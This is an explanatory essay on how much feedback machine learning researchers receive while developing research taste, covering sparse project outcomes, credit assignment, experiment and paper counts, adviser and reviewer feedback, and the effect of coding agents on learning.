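# How much feedback machine learning researchers receive while developing research taste

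## What is research taste, and why does it matter how much feedback it takes to learn?

Research taste is the judgement a researcher uses to decide questions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem to work on, which experiment to run next, and whether an odd result is worth investigating. The term is common in machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data. People who write about taste mostly treat it as something researchers learn, but how they learn it is less clear. A machine learning project takes months, so a researcher completes perhaps a few dozen in a career, and often finds out only at the end of each one whether it was worth doing. If that is the only feedback researchers get, they learn a difficult skill from very little of it.

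This has become a practical matter because AI companies want to automate AI research. They have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, and they may have to construct such data for most parts of the research process (Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026). Mahajan, Yilin and yix, who propose a way to measure taste in language models in *TastyBench* (2025), expect taste to matter for automated research because a lab with good taste gets more out of the same computing power.

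### Strategic and tactical taste

Some definitions of research taste are broader than others. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Research Taste*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, similarly defines it as the intuition that leads researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda includes every open-ended decision in a project, so taste also covers telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that separates two hypotheses, and picking out the one claim worth communicating from a mess of findings.

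The wider definition of research taste includes both strategic and tactical taste. Researchers use strategic taste to choose problems and directions, and they wait months or years for the results. They use tactical taste to design and interpret single experiments, which give results in minutes to days. Mahajan and colleagues compare strategic taste to choosing a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it.

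Suppose a doctoral student has six months and must make a strategic decision between inventing a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and finding a better way to filter training data. She won't know whether she chose well until the work is finished, and perhaps not until other people have built on it or ignored it. Three months in, her model's error jumps during a training run. She suspects either a bad batch of data or a learning rate that is too high, and needs a test to distinguish between them. A good test is to rerun that stretch with the batches in a different order, since a jump that moves with a particular batch suggests the data is at fault. Choosing the test is a tactical decision, and she gets the result the same afternoon.

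Much of the disagreement about how little feedback researchers get comes from using different definitions of taste. The student made one decision of taste in six months by Olah's definition, but hundreds by Nanda's, and she had quick results on many of them. Nanda defines taste broadly because he thinks judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part of it often helps with the rest. If he is right, researchers who spend afternoons debugging training runs also learn something about choosing projects. If he is wrong, they learn mostly about training runs.

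### One project, hundreds of decisions, one verdict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries things and receives a score, called a reward, for what it did. Suppose the student makes 300 decisions during her six-month project, from how large a model to use to when to stop looking for a bug, and a conference then accepts or rejects her paper. If she learns from nothing else, she gets one reward for 300 decisions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sparse reward, because rewards are rare compared with the number of decisions she has to learn to make.

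She then has to work out which of the 300 decisions helped and which hurt, a problem known as credit assignment. A rejected paper may contain 280 good decisions and one fatal one. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, the naive policy gradient, makes every decision in the sequence, good or bad, a little more likely after a good score and a little less likely after a bad one. The resulting errors in credit average out only over a great many attempts.

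We can estimate roughly how many projects a learner would need. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise (about 0.72 bits if only one project in five succeeds). Thirty projects with 300 decisions each therefore yield at most 30 bits for 9,000 decisions. Learning would be easier if the verdict were a precise numerical score. If each decision is a random choice between a better and a worse option, with equal odds, and all 300 count equally, then any one decision accounts for 1/300 of the variation in the score. Its correlation with the score is 1/√300, or about 0.06. To get that correlation two standard errors away from zero, a learner who saw only decisions and scores would need about 4 × 300 = 1,200 projects, which would take 600 years at two projects a year.

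Nobody learns research this way. People see intermediate results, reason about causes, and know beforehand that some decisions matter more than others. The same formula also gives a much smaller number of projects for a decision with a large effect. A decision that accounted for a fifth of the variation would stand out after about 20 projects, and the choice of problem could well be that important. But no two problems are alike, so the student would still have to learn what the good ones have in common, which is harder than noticing that option A tends to beat option B.

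Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or trial. It is a property of the learner, so it differs from sparseness, which is a property of the feedback. Someone who gets good at research after a handful of projects may have learned an unusual amount from each piece of feedback, or the feedback may have been a small part of what she learned from.

### Scores, labels and examples

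The student in her second month, undecided between two follow-up experiments, could pick one, finish the project and get a score of 6 out of 10 from a reviewer. She would then have a rating of the work she did, but she still wouldn't know what the other experiment would have found.

Her adviser could instead look at both plans and choose the second because the first cannot distinguish between her two hypotheses. This gives her a label, an answer to that particular decision, before she has spent any time carrying it out. Since the label applies to one decision, there is hardly any credit to assign. But labels can be wrong. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers whose replies Olah collected, blamed most of his research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected.

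The student may instead learn from a colleague who faced the same choice last year, by watching how it turned out or reading about it in a paper. That gives her an example, which is someone else's decision together with its result. She didn't have to do the work herself, but she didn't get to choose the example, and published examples are mostly ones that worked.

Machine learning has a counterpart for each of these. Reinforcement learning uses scores, supervised learning uses labels, and a model can also train on records of what other people or programs did. In practice these kinds of feedback overlap. Olah suggests, for instance, that a researcher list ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, which produces scores. The two would then discuss the ideas on which they still disagree, which produces something closer to labels.

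Feedback, in the broad sense, is any information about how good a decision was, and reward is one kind of feedback. Counting only the rewards at the end of projects gives a few dozen in a career, while also counting labels and examples gives far more. Both counts can be correct, and the dispute is over which one matches what people learn taste from.

### The case that feedback is sparse

Olah gives the best-known short statement of the view that researchers get little feedback on their taste. He writes that finding out whether a research idea is good often takes months, so "you only really get a few pieces of feedback on your taste ...". At three pieces a year, a student would get fifteen during a five-year doctorate. Olah offers no data for the figure and labels the piece a rough note that he might not stand by on reflection. Still, his estimate seems reasonable given how long it takes to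 carry out an idea and see the result.

Nanda reaches much the same conclusion by comparing a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts out bad and needs a lot of varied training data to become good. He thinks taste is hard to learn mainly because researchers don't get much data. He says a researcher can sometimes learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but learning whether the idea behind it was any good can take months. He therefore expects strategic taste to develop more slowly than tactical taste, and tells beginners not to worry when it does.

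Olah describes many of his exercises as ways of getting proxy feedback on more ideas, faster. Besides a mentor's ratings, he recommends paying attention when other people try an idea you have also had. A researcher who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one she carries out, so other people's papers will sometimes test her ideas without her having to do the work. He also suggests interviewing colleagues about how they pick problems, reading the history of science, and asking where your own research community has recently been wrong. He grants that this feedback is usually worse than the result of doing the work, but hopes to make up for that by getting orders of magnitude more of it.

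Relying on a mentor's ratings instead of real tests can be a good trade. If a rating has ten times the error variance of a test, a hundred ratings are worth about ten tests, provided that the errors are independent. A single mentor's errors will not be independent, because anything the mentor overlooks will be missing from all hundred ratings.

Nanda's remedies overlap with Olah's. He recommends learning from mentors above all, and also from papers, which he considers biased but useful. He also wants researchers to learn more from each result by writing down a prediction beforehand and reviewing what went wrong afterwards. He advises beginners to prefer projects that give partial results early.

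The two writers people would most naturally cite for the claim that taste comes from a handful of outcomes make a narrower claim. They say that one source of feedback, the outcomes of a researcher's own projects, is slow and sparse, and then they explain how to learn from others.

### What would follow for AI

The sparse view matters for AI because of a problem with training models on long tasks. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes it in the first question of his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), which offered $20,000 in prizes for short answers. He recalls that a couple of years earlier, some people thought progress would slow as companies relied more on reinforcement learning. As tasks lengthen, a model has to do days' worth of work before anyone can see whether the work is correct, so under a naive policy gradient the reward per unit of computation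 falls. Companies had also just increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude, between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and could not immediately do so again. Yet progress stayed fast and may even have sped up, and Patel asked what the earlier reasoning had missed.

Models do get less feedback per token as tasks get longer. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, models learning from their longest chains of reasoning probably gained less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Longer tasks use many more tokens. The evaluation group METR let o3 use about 16 million for each task in one of its test suites. METR was testing o3, not training it, but a training run that gave one pass or fail for an attempt of that length would supply at most one bit per 16 million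 tokens, a limit 1,600 times lower.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) replied to Patel in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*. He suspects that companies have been getting far more useful computation out of the same hardware, largely by fixing silly mistakes. He cites a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. He adds that some recent gains may come from traits such as persistence, which a company can instil without vast amounts of computation. On this account, reward provides as little feedback as the pessimists said, but other improvements have made up for that.

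Human researchers suggest another possible answer, which is that thin reward was never such an obstacle. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Researchers learn strategic taste from the outcomes of their own projects, and a career supplies only a few dozen of these.
2. Some researchers nevertheless acquire good strategic taste.
3. So a few dozen rewards can be enough to teach it.
4. What is enough for a person could be enough for an AI system.
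5. So slow and rare feedback need not stop AI systems from learning research taste.

This argument is a reconstruction. Olah and Nanda were advising people and drew no such conclusion about machines. Patel asked a question that the argument would answer, but he did not propose the argument himself.

Outcomes alone are weaker evidence than they seem that some researchers have good taste. Imagine 1,000 researchers who choose projects at random, each project having a one in five chance of success. After ten projects each, about 33 of them would have succeeded at least half the time, and their colleagues would probably credit them with good taste. Olah gives a similar warning about survivorship bias in his comment on Szegedy's story of doing his best work on ideas that everybody had dismissed. Few people would conclude that taste is all luck, but the fewer outcomes there are, the harder it is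 for colleagues, and for the researcher trying to learn from those outcomes, to tell taste from luck.

Drawing conclusions about AI systems from people is more contentious. Someone who accepts that people learn research taste from a few dozen outcomes could argue that they manage this only because they are far more sample-efficient than current AI, so their success is no guide to what a model could do. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's models. He is writing about language and driving, not research taste, and he leaves open whether AI systems could automate AI research without closing the gap. If the low end of his range applied to taste, a model would need at least 30,000 outcomes where a person needs thirty, and each would come from a project lasting months. Forethought expects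 AI systems to still be less sample-efficient than people when they first match human researchers, and to reach that level by training on orders of magnitude more relevant data.

Although they disagree about machines, the optimist and the pessimist both assume that a researcher's strategic taste comes from a few dozen project outcomes. That premise is the one most open to challenge. During her six months, the student also ran small experiments, heard her adviser's objections to her plans, read reviews of her earlier work and watched other people in the lab succeed and fail. If much of her taste came from this feedback, she had far more to learn from than either side assumed, so she isn't good evidence that people learn taste extraordinarily efficiently. But the challenge succeeds only if the additional feedback helped her learn which projects to choose, and some of it plainly did not. For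 example, she traced a jump in the error to a bad batch of data by rerunning an experiment, but that didn't help her judge whether filtering data had been worth six months of her time.

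## How many results does a researcher's own work produce?

Papers show roughly how many projects a researcher completes, and training logs and research journals show roughly how many experiments she runs along the way.

### Papers per researcher

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, counted computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. The average active author appeared on 2.36 papers a year in 2023–25, up from 1.54 in 2010–12. Teams grew faster, from 2.64 authors per paper to 4.75. If credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, the average author's output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50. A researcher today therefore has her name on more papers but makes fewer of the decisions in each. These averages leave out anyone who published nothing that year, so they overstate output in a typical year of a career.

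First authorship better indicates who led the work. Li and colleagues ranked authors by how many papers they had led in 2018–20 and followed the top 5%. Among those who led at least one paper in both 2021 and 2025, the median was two papers in each year. At that rate, a typical researcher even in this unusually productive group would lead about twenty papers in ten years.

A researcher can lead a paper without having chosen its subject. Ethan Perez (2024) writes in *Tips for empirical alignment research* that he has often scoped and set the direction of a junior collaborator's first project himself. He judges these collaborators more on how well they carry out the work. If the project fails, that reflects more on his strategic taste than on theirs. A student's first one or two papers may therefore not test her own choice of problem.

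Counts for doctoral students in machine learning are hard to find. *What PhD students really want* (2010), a survey in astronomy, found that students aimed to write 3.1 journal papers during the degree, while staff expected them to write 2.2. Machine learning researchers probably write more, because they publish mainly at conferences, where papers are shorter and deadlines more frequent. But a student who leads three papers in five years still gets far fewer than the fifteen pieces of feedback implied by Olah's estimate.

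### Abandoned projects and "a few dozen"

Publication counts leave out most of a researcher's failed attempts, although the researcher learned something from them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) observes that many promising ideas in AI turn out not to work, and that researchers can find this out only by implementing them.

The number of results depends on what counts as a project. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, writes that a researcher can have "tens of failed projects per year" and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. Someone with twenty failures a year spends less than three weeks on each on average, so these projects are much smaller than the student's six-month project. A researcher may also drop a project because a rival published first or her funding ran out, and never learn whether the idea was good.

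The usual figure of a few dozen outcomes follows from moderate assumptions. A researcher who leads two papers and abandons one other project each year gets thirty outcomes in ten years. The table compares this with other ways of counting.

| Whose outcomes | Per year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average active author, all papers with her name on them | 2.36 | 24 |
| Average active author, credit shared equally | 0.50 | 5 |
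| Median author in the productive group, papers she led | 2 | 20 |
| The same author, plus one abandoned project a year | 3 | 30 |
| A researcher with twenty small failed projects a year | 20 | 200 |

"A few dozen" is thus about right for a productive researcher who leads her own projects for a decade, and too high for most other people. Li and colleagues found that 56% of the roughly 156,000 authors who posted a computer science paper in 2021 posted none in 2025. Some were still doing research, perhaps at companies that publish little, but many will have left after only a few projects. "A few dozen" is too low for someone who works as Wei does, making many quick attempts and few long ones.

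Those quick attempts each provide little information because almost all of them fail. If a researcher makes twenty attempts a year and produces one seminal work in three years, one attempt in sixty succeeds. At that rate, each outcome carries about 0.12 bits on average, and all sixty carry about 7 bits. Nine slower projects over the same three years, each with a one in five chance of success, carry about 6.5 bits. The fast researcher therefore learns much more than the slow one only if she learns something from her failures besides the fact that they failed.

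### What one outcome teaches

The verdict on a project arrives late. If the student's project takes six months and a conference takes four more to decide on the paper, she will have chosen her next project and be most of the way through it before she hears the decision.

The verdict also depends on both how good her idea was and how well she carried it out. Suppose half of her ideas are good, and she carries out half of her projects properly, whatever the idea. When she carries out a project properly, a good idea always works and a poor one works one time in five. When she doesn't, the project always fails. If a project succeeds, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the idea was good from 50% to 83%. If it fails, which happens 70% of the time, she should lower it only to 36%, because she may have spoiled a good idea. On average, the outcome gives her about 0.15 bits of information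 about whether the idea was good.

Suppose she then spends a week finding out whether she carried the project out properly. If she did and it still failed, the idea was poor. If she didn't, the failure isn't evidence about the idea, and her estimate of the chance that it was good should return to 50%. The average information she gets about the idea doubles to about 0.3 bits.

That is still not much, and it concerns an idea she will probably never try again. The greater benefit of looking back is that she may find a reason for the result that applies to other projects, which a yes-or-no verdict could not give her. For instance, if her data filter failed because the model had already learned to ignore bad examples, she has grounds to doubt similar filtering projects.

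Wei says that while working on deep research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports, he made many decisions on a hunch without testing them separately. He later spent a month ablating them, which means removing or reversing each one to see what changed. He says the experiments taught him lessons about which kinds of reinforcement learning work well.

A researcher can assign credit to a single decision by rerunning the work with that decision reversed, which may take only a few runs. A learner who sees only final scores would need about 1,200 projects to detect the decision's effect. But the rerun only measures the effect on the model's performance, and a student can't relive the same six months with a different choice of problem.

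People disagree about how much a failure can teach. A commenter on Perez's post argues that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that failing to get one idea to work yields little general knowledge. The commenter would rather try many different approaches until one produces an insight that generalises. That makes sense when a failure could have a dozen causes and each takes a week to rule out, but finding the cause seems better when a rerun takes only an afternoon.

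### Thousands of runs, about a hundred questions

The best public record of the experiments behind a single paper is in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). To find out how much energy it takes to develop a language-processing model, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum went through the logs of every training job for a system that Strubell and others had published in 2018. The project used 4,789 jobs over 172 days. The shortest crashed after three minutes, the longest ran for nine days, and the average was 52 hours. All these jobs led to one very good verdict, when the 2018 paper won an award at a leading conference.

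Those jobs belonged to 123 small grid searches. In a grid search, a researcher trains the same model with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the layers, and keeps the best combination. Each search had 39 jobs on average, but for most purposes they produced one result between them, which was how well that version of the model performs when properly tuned.

The effective sample size of a set of correlated results is the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For *n* results that all have correlation *r* with each other, it is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If the 39 jobs in a search have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence about the idea as two independent tests, and so does a sweep of 100 settings with the same correlation. The researcher also learns from the sweep which settings work, which may save her time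 on the next model.

So 123 is a much better estimate than 4,789 of how many questions the project answered. That is five a week. If the project involved 300 decisions, as the student's did, about two in five could have had their own search. The true number of questions could be lower than 123, since some searches probably tested no new idea and just retuned the model for another dataset, or higher, since a researcher can learn from a plot or a single odd example without starting a search.

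Newer records come largely from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *TraceML* (2026) compares 430 people's development histories from seven competitions with runs by AI agents. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) also uses Kaggle histories, but includes only people who made at least eight scored public submissions during a competition. These records are useful for studying tactical taste because each version has a score. However, the organisers choose the problem and the measure of success for the competitors.

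### How often results arrive

Several researchers describe a pace of about one result a day. Wei writes of deciding each day which experiment to run, writing the code and paying for the computation to get the answer. Perez's example of someone working really well is a collaborator who discusses an idea with him one day and reports the next day whether it worked, though he calls some of his standards a very high bar. Laurence Liang, in his personal rules for research, suggests running at least one experiment a day. Five results a week for 46 weeks would make 230 a year, close to the rate in Strubell's logs.

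These are mostly descriptions of how research should go. *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, kept in public in November and December 2023, is a better source on how it actually goes. Kwa works on AI safety, and he started the journal because he thought junior researchers in the field had poor feedback. From 13 November to 5 December he recorded about five results, or one and a half a week: a flaw in one experiment, a counterexample, a benchmark that finally ran, a proof sketch and a puzzling test result that turned out to be correct. During that time he also took a holiday and spent several days on applications, as researchers do, and he won't have written down every small test.

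Much of the gap between one result a day and Kwa's rate comes from time spent getting things to run. The machine learning researcher Leo Gao writes in *leogao's shortform* that he once assumed he would outgrow this, but now thinks anyone doing new work will always spend most of their time "fixing random stupid things". A run that crashes because of a mismatched software version is a kind of result, but it gives the researcher no evidence about the idea being tested.

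Kwa's rate gives a low estimate of roughly 70 results a year, and Strubell's a high estimate of roughly 250. Over ten years, that is 700 to 2,500 results. A researcher with thirty project outcomes would have 23 to 83 smaller results for each one.

How much she learns from a small result depends on what she expected. If she is 90% sure of the answer, and that confidence is justified, the experiment gives her about half a bit of information on average. At 230 experiments a year, she gets over 100 bits, compared with about 2 bits from three project outcomes. But the two totals measure information about different questions, and the 100 bits may not help her choose projects. She also learns less if she never forms an expectation, because then no result can surprise her.

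### One week in Kwa's journal

On 12 November 2023 Kwa had six projects under way. Three of them moved during the following week.

In the first, he was studying how KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves. He had trained a sparse mask, which alters a small part of the program's neural network, to make the program choose the worst move instead of the best. Early runs looked promising, since the altered network's moves were almost as bad as possible. But Kwa suspected a trick, so on Monday he looked at the moves themselves and found that the network was simply playing in one of two corners.

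The second project was theoretical work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it. A colleague had an idea for extending the project's results, and on Tuesday night Kwa and another researcher found a counterexample. They had hoped the problem would go away if very large errors in the measure were rare enough, but it doesn't.

For the third, Kwa was writing a new method for finding circuits, the small sets of connections in a network that carry out a particular task. He guessed that the basic algorithm would take two days, and it did.

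| Expected | Result | About the experiment | About the method | About the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altered Go network might be using a trick | It plays in two corners | The training let it succeed trivially, so the next run should forbid moves near the edge | The mask can produce bad play, but nobody knows yet whether it reveals planning | Still alive, after about 14 days' work |
| Rare large errors would be enough to avoid Goodhart's law | A counterexample | There was none to run | The proposed extension fails | A general theorem will be harder to prove |
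| Two days to write the circuit finder | Two days | Nothing yet | Kwa can build it, but hasn't compared it with its rivals | Nothing yet |

Kwa got clear answers about experiments and methods that week, but did not learn whether any of the projects was worth doing. The Go result was the most useful of the three because it came with a reason and a remedy. It came late, though, and Kwa wrote that he wished he had made the check earlier. Looking at what a model is doing before trusting its score is a lesson in tactical taste that he could use in any project.

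Results can also take much longer to understand than to produce. Two weeks later Kwa tried his circuit finder on a small network in which the correct circuit was known to have 11 connections. It returned a circuit with only two, which did the task almost perfectly. He suspected a bug and spent much of a week writing tests, but there was no bug. He checked circuits by swapping in activity from a different input and seeing whether the output got worse. The parts of the network missing from the small circuit behaved identically on every valid input, so swapping made no difference, and he ended up learning more about this check than about his circuit finder.

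Meanwhile, he had begun to reconsider the project's direction for reasons outside the project. He found a paper that already did more than half of what he had wanted circuit finding to achieve, and after talking with another researcher, he thought he should perhaps pursue that goal directly. He expected to have to choose between doing so and continuing with circuit finding, but a week later he was still working on his circuit finder.

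Researchers also influence which results they get by choosing what to work on. After listing three problems with existing circuit finders, Kwa decided to start with the one that seemed severe and had "the best feedback loops". He was already worried that a method that did well on small artificial networks might do worse on real ones, and he expected that question to be slow and messy to answer. A researcher who chooses work this way will get plenty of results, but fewer on the questions where good judgement is scarcest.

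### Have coding agents increased the count?

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for a person, should raise these numbers. In *My week using Claude Code*, the researcher haewonc divides the work into five steps: having an idea, implementing it, writing code to run the experiments, writing code to analyse them, and looking at the results. The middle three used to take most of the time. When haewonc wanted to test a method with two possible architectures and two sensitive settings on six benchmarks, an agent wrote both architectures and the script for the sweep. That left more time for the first and last steps, where haewonc thinks the real research happens.

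Nobody appears to have counted experiments per researcher before and after coding agents arrived, so the evidence is mostly about speed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and comparing this with the time people actually spent gave a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13. The author regards these figures as soft upper bounds and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

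METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that this is because people use AI for extra tasks that now take little time but were never very important. A researcher who runs three times as many experiments may likewise be adding experiments she had been right to skip. The survey answers may also be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the 2026 survey replied.

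Agents also can't do much about training time. Suppose the student spends one day writing the code for an experiment that then runs for two days, close to the average in Strubell's logs. An agent that makes her three times as fast at writing code shortens the cycle from 3 days to 2⅓, so she sees 29% more results. To do better, she has to run several experiments at once, which takes more hardware, or find smaller experiments that answer the same question. For small experiments, the gain could be very large. The agents in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* made eight to ten attempts at a Kaggle problem in eight hours, which is at least as many public submissions as the study required of a person over a whole competition.

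Researchers were not clearly finishing projects more often by 2025. Li and colleagues found that authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 produced 41% more in 2025, with credit for each paper split equally among its authors. The study didn't measure how much of this increase was due to AI, and these authors were also four years further into their careers. Across all active authors, output per person fell by 1% because so many newcomers had joined. Data from 2025 are also too early to show the effect of the agents that researchers have used since.

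### What researchers lose by delegating

More results may not help if the researcher learns less from each. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in programming and education that compared people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a learning task with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and weren't significantly faster at the task. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to delegate, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

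In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Half could use an agent that edited their code, and the rest could use a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent did better on this first task but knew much less about their own code afterwards. All the students then had to extend the game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better, even though they started from more complete programs. Among students who had done equally well on the first task, those who had used the chatbot did better on the second.

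AI help doesn't always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials, including one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where people who asked for help did worse after losing it, and attributes this to how much they had kept thinking for themselves.

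None of these experiments measured research taste, and they lasted hours or weeks. Anthropic is running a longer experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to its coding agent, but it hasn't published the results yet. That experiment will be more relevant, although the participants aren't machine learning researchers and the main outcome is productivity.

What a machine learning researcher learns from an experiment depends largely on which step she delegates. If she writes down what she expects, has an agent build and run the experiment, and then studies the result herself, she still gets nearly all the feedback on her idea. She loses practice at writing code, which may not matter much for taste, but she may find it harder to tell a discovery from a bug. Kwa could trust his two-connection circuit only after a week of testing code that he had written and understood. Charles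 Low, who has tried different degrees of delegation on machine learning experiments, found that doing most of the work himself was slowest but gave him the best understanding.

She loses more if the agent also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Suppose agents raise her experiments from five a week to fifteen, but she examines only four and reads a summary of the rest. Her logs will contain three times as many results, but she will make and check fewer predictions. In response to Perez's advice on getting ideas to work quickly, a commenter on his post argues that now that anyone with an agent can run a batch of experiments, the hard part is keeping a sense of direction and understanding what the results mean.

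## How much do advisers, reviewers and audiences tell a researcher?

An experiment can show the student that her data filter lowers a model's error by 2%, but she has to ask people whether anyone needs such a filter. She gets people's judgments of her work fairly often, from her adviser in meetings, from reviewers when she submits a paper, and from colleagues when she presents. They can also judge a project before she has spent six months on it.

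### Time with an adviser

Doctoral students differ in how much time they get with their advisers. In a Nature (2025) survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students across the sciences, about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. In the UK and Germany the share was about 60%. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that of 568 students in the United States in the same survey, 273 had less than an hour a week, 249 had one to three hours, and 43 had more than three.

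Most respondents to the *2021 Stanford CS PhD Student Climate Survey Report* (Kuditipudi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) discussed their research with their adviser every week. The survey received 161 complete responses, from about half of the department's doctoral students, many of them in machine learning. Contact is less consistent elsewhere. The University of California's *Academic Doctoral Student Advising Experiences*, a 2023 survey covering all academic fields, found that 34% of students had met their adviser at most twice in the previous term, while 31% had met seven times or more. In Belgium, F.R.S.-FNRS's *Supervision during PhD* asked 836 people with doctorates how often they had met their supervisors; 178 said several times a week, and 156 said only once a month.

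These surveys counted meetings and hours, so the number of judgements is a guess. An adviser might make four in a typical meeting: this experiment isn't worth running, that result looks like a bug, the main claim needs another comparison, and the third section should be cut. At that rate, a student with 46 weekly meetings a year would get about 180 judgements, and one with ten meetings would get 40. Even 40 is far more than the two or three project outcomes a student might get in the same year.

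Advisers can only judge what students tell them, though. One Stanford student wrote that they were reluctant to raise research difficulties because they feared looking weak and getting a worse recommendation later. When an adviser also writes the references, students will sometimes leave out problems, and the advice they get may not suit the actual project.

### What a critique adds to a score

Most conference reviews are between 300 and 1,100 tokens long, according to *Re2* (2025), a dataset of reviews and authors' replies. Much of a review is summary and politeness, but the useful part can be much more informative than the score, which carries at most 2.6 bits on a six-point scale.

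Suppose that exactly one of the 300 decisions in the student's project was a fatal mistake. If each decision is equally likely to be the mistake, identifying it takes 8.2 bits of information. A rejection provides none of them, because it doesn't point to any particular decision. A reviewer who picks out the mistake half the time, and some other decision otherwise, still gives her about 3.1 bits. The review also gives her a short list of decisions to check, which is most of what she needs to work out which one caused the failure.

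A reviewer's reason can teach a researcher more than a score alone. Suppose she reports that filtering the training data improved her model, and the reviewer objects that she trained that model for longer than the one she compared it with, so the extra training could explain the improvement. She can rerun the comparison with equal training and find out within days whether the reviewer was right. If so, she has also learned to check for equal training in every future comparison.

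Criticism of the choice of problem is harder to use. If a reviewer writes that nobody needs another data filter, the researcher has no experiment to rerun. She can only ask why the reviewer thinks so, and the reviewer may not answer.

### Learning to predict a mentor

To learn more from a mentor's answers, Nanda suggests that a student predict the answer and the reasoning behind it before asking whether to run experiment A or B, or whether a result is interesting. When the answer differs from her prediction, she should work out what the mentor knew or noticed that she had missed. He also recommends that she repeat the mentor's argument in her own words and ask what she has left out, until the mentor agrees that she has it right.

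A researcher who predicts each answer before asking can easily see which answers are worth studying. If she predicts 70% of 180 answers correctly in a year, she has 54 disagreements to examine, each about a decision she was facing at the time. If she asks and complies without predicting, she may not notice that she would have chosen differently.

Nanda's method follows the decisions of a project already under way, while Olah's exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* has a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, including ones the student may never try. A mentor could rate twenty ideas in an hour, whereas trying them at two a year would take the student a decade. Preetum Nakkiran, another of the researchers whose suggestions Olah collected, prefers more depth on fewer ideas. Before committing more than a month to a project, he writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the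 answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, and then asks for feedback. A critic can then disagree with his reasons, which a one-line idea would not include.

All this is practitioners' advice, based on their own experience and that of people they have mentored. A proper test would randomly assign some students to predict their mentors' answers and see, a year later, who judged new projects better. The closest studies measure outcomes other than judgement. *Nature*'s survey found that 69% of students with under an hour a week of supervision were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, against about 82% of those with more. *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* found that the quality of students' relationships with their advisers was among the best predictors of their research progress, and that students whose advisers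 gave useful feedback felt better prepared for their careers. But students may get on better with their advisers because they are already doing well.

Interviews at least suggest that advisers talk about the right things for developing research taste. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States* reports interviews with 32 students about whom they learned from. Thirty said their supervisor was very important or most important to their work. They valued supervisors for guidance on the project as a whole, and only a few said they had learned technical skills from them. One student met her supervisor weekly to discuss her current work and the big picture. Another described his supervisor as "the person who decides everything I'll have to do". Both were getting expert judgement, but the second student may have had little practice using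 his own.

### How many reviews a researcher gets

At machine learning conferences, several reviewers score each paper and write comments, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) collected 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counted 18,789 submissions that received ratings that year, so each had about four reviews on average.

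Most researchers don't submit many papers to any one conference. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, another of the field's main conferences. The conference's 23,882 authors were named on an average of 1.55 submissions each, and about three quarters had only one. A few researchers submit far more, so ICLR has set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, though fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that the year before.

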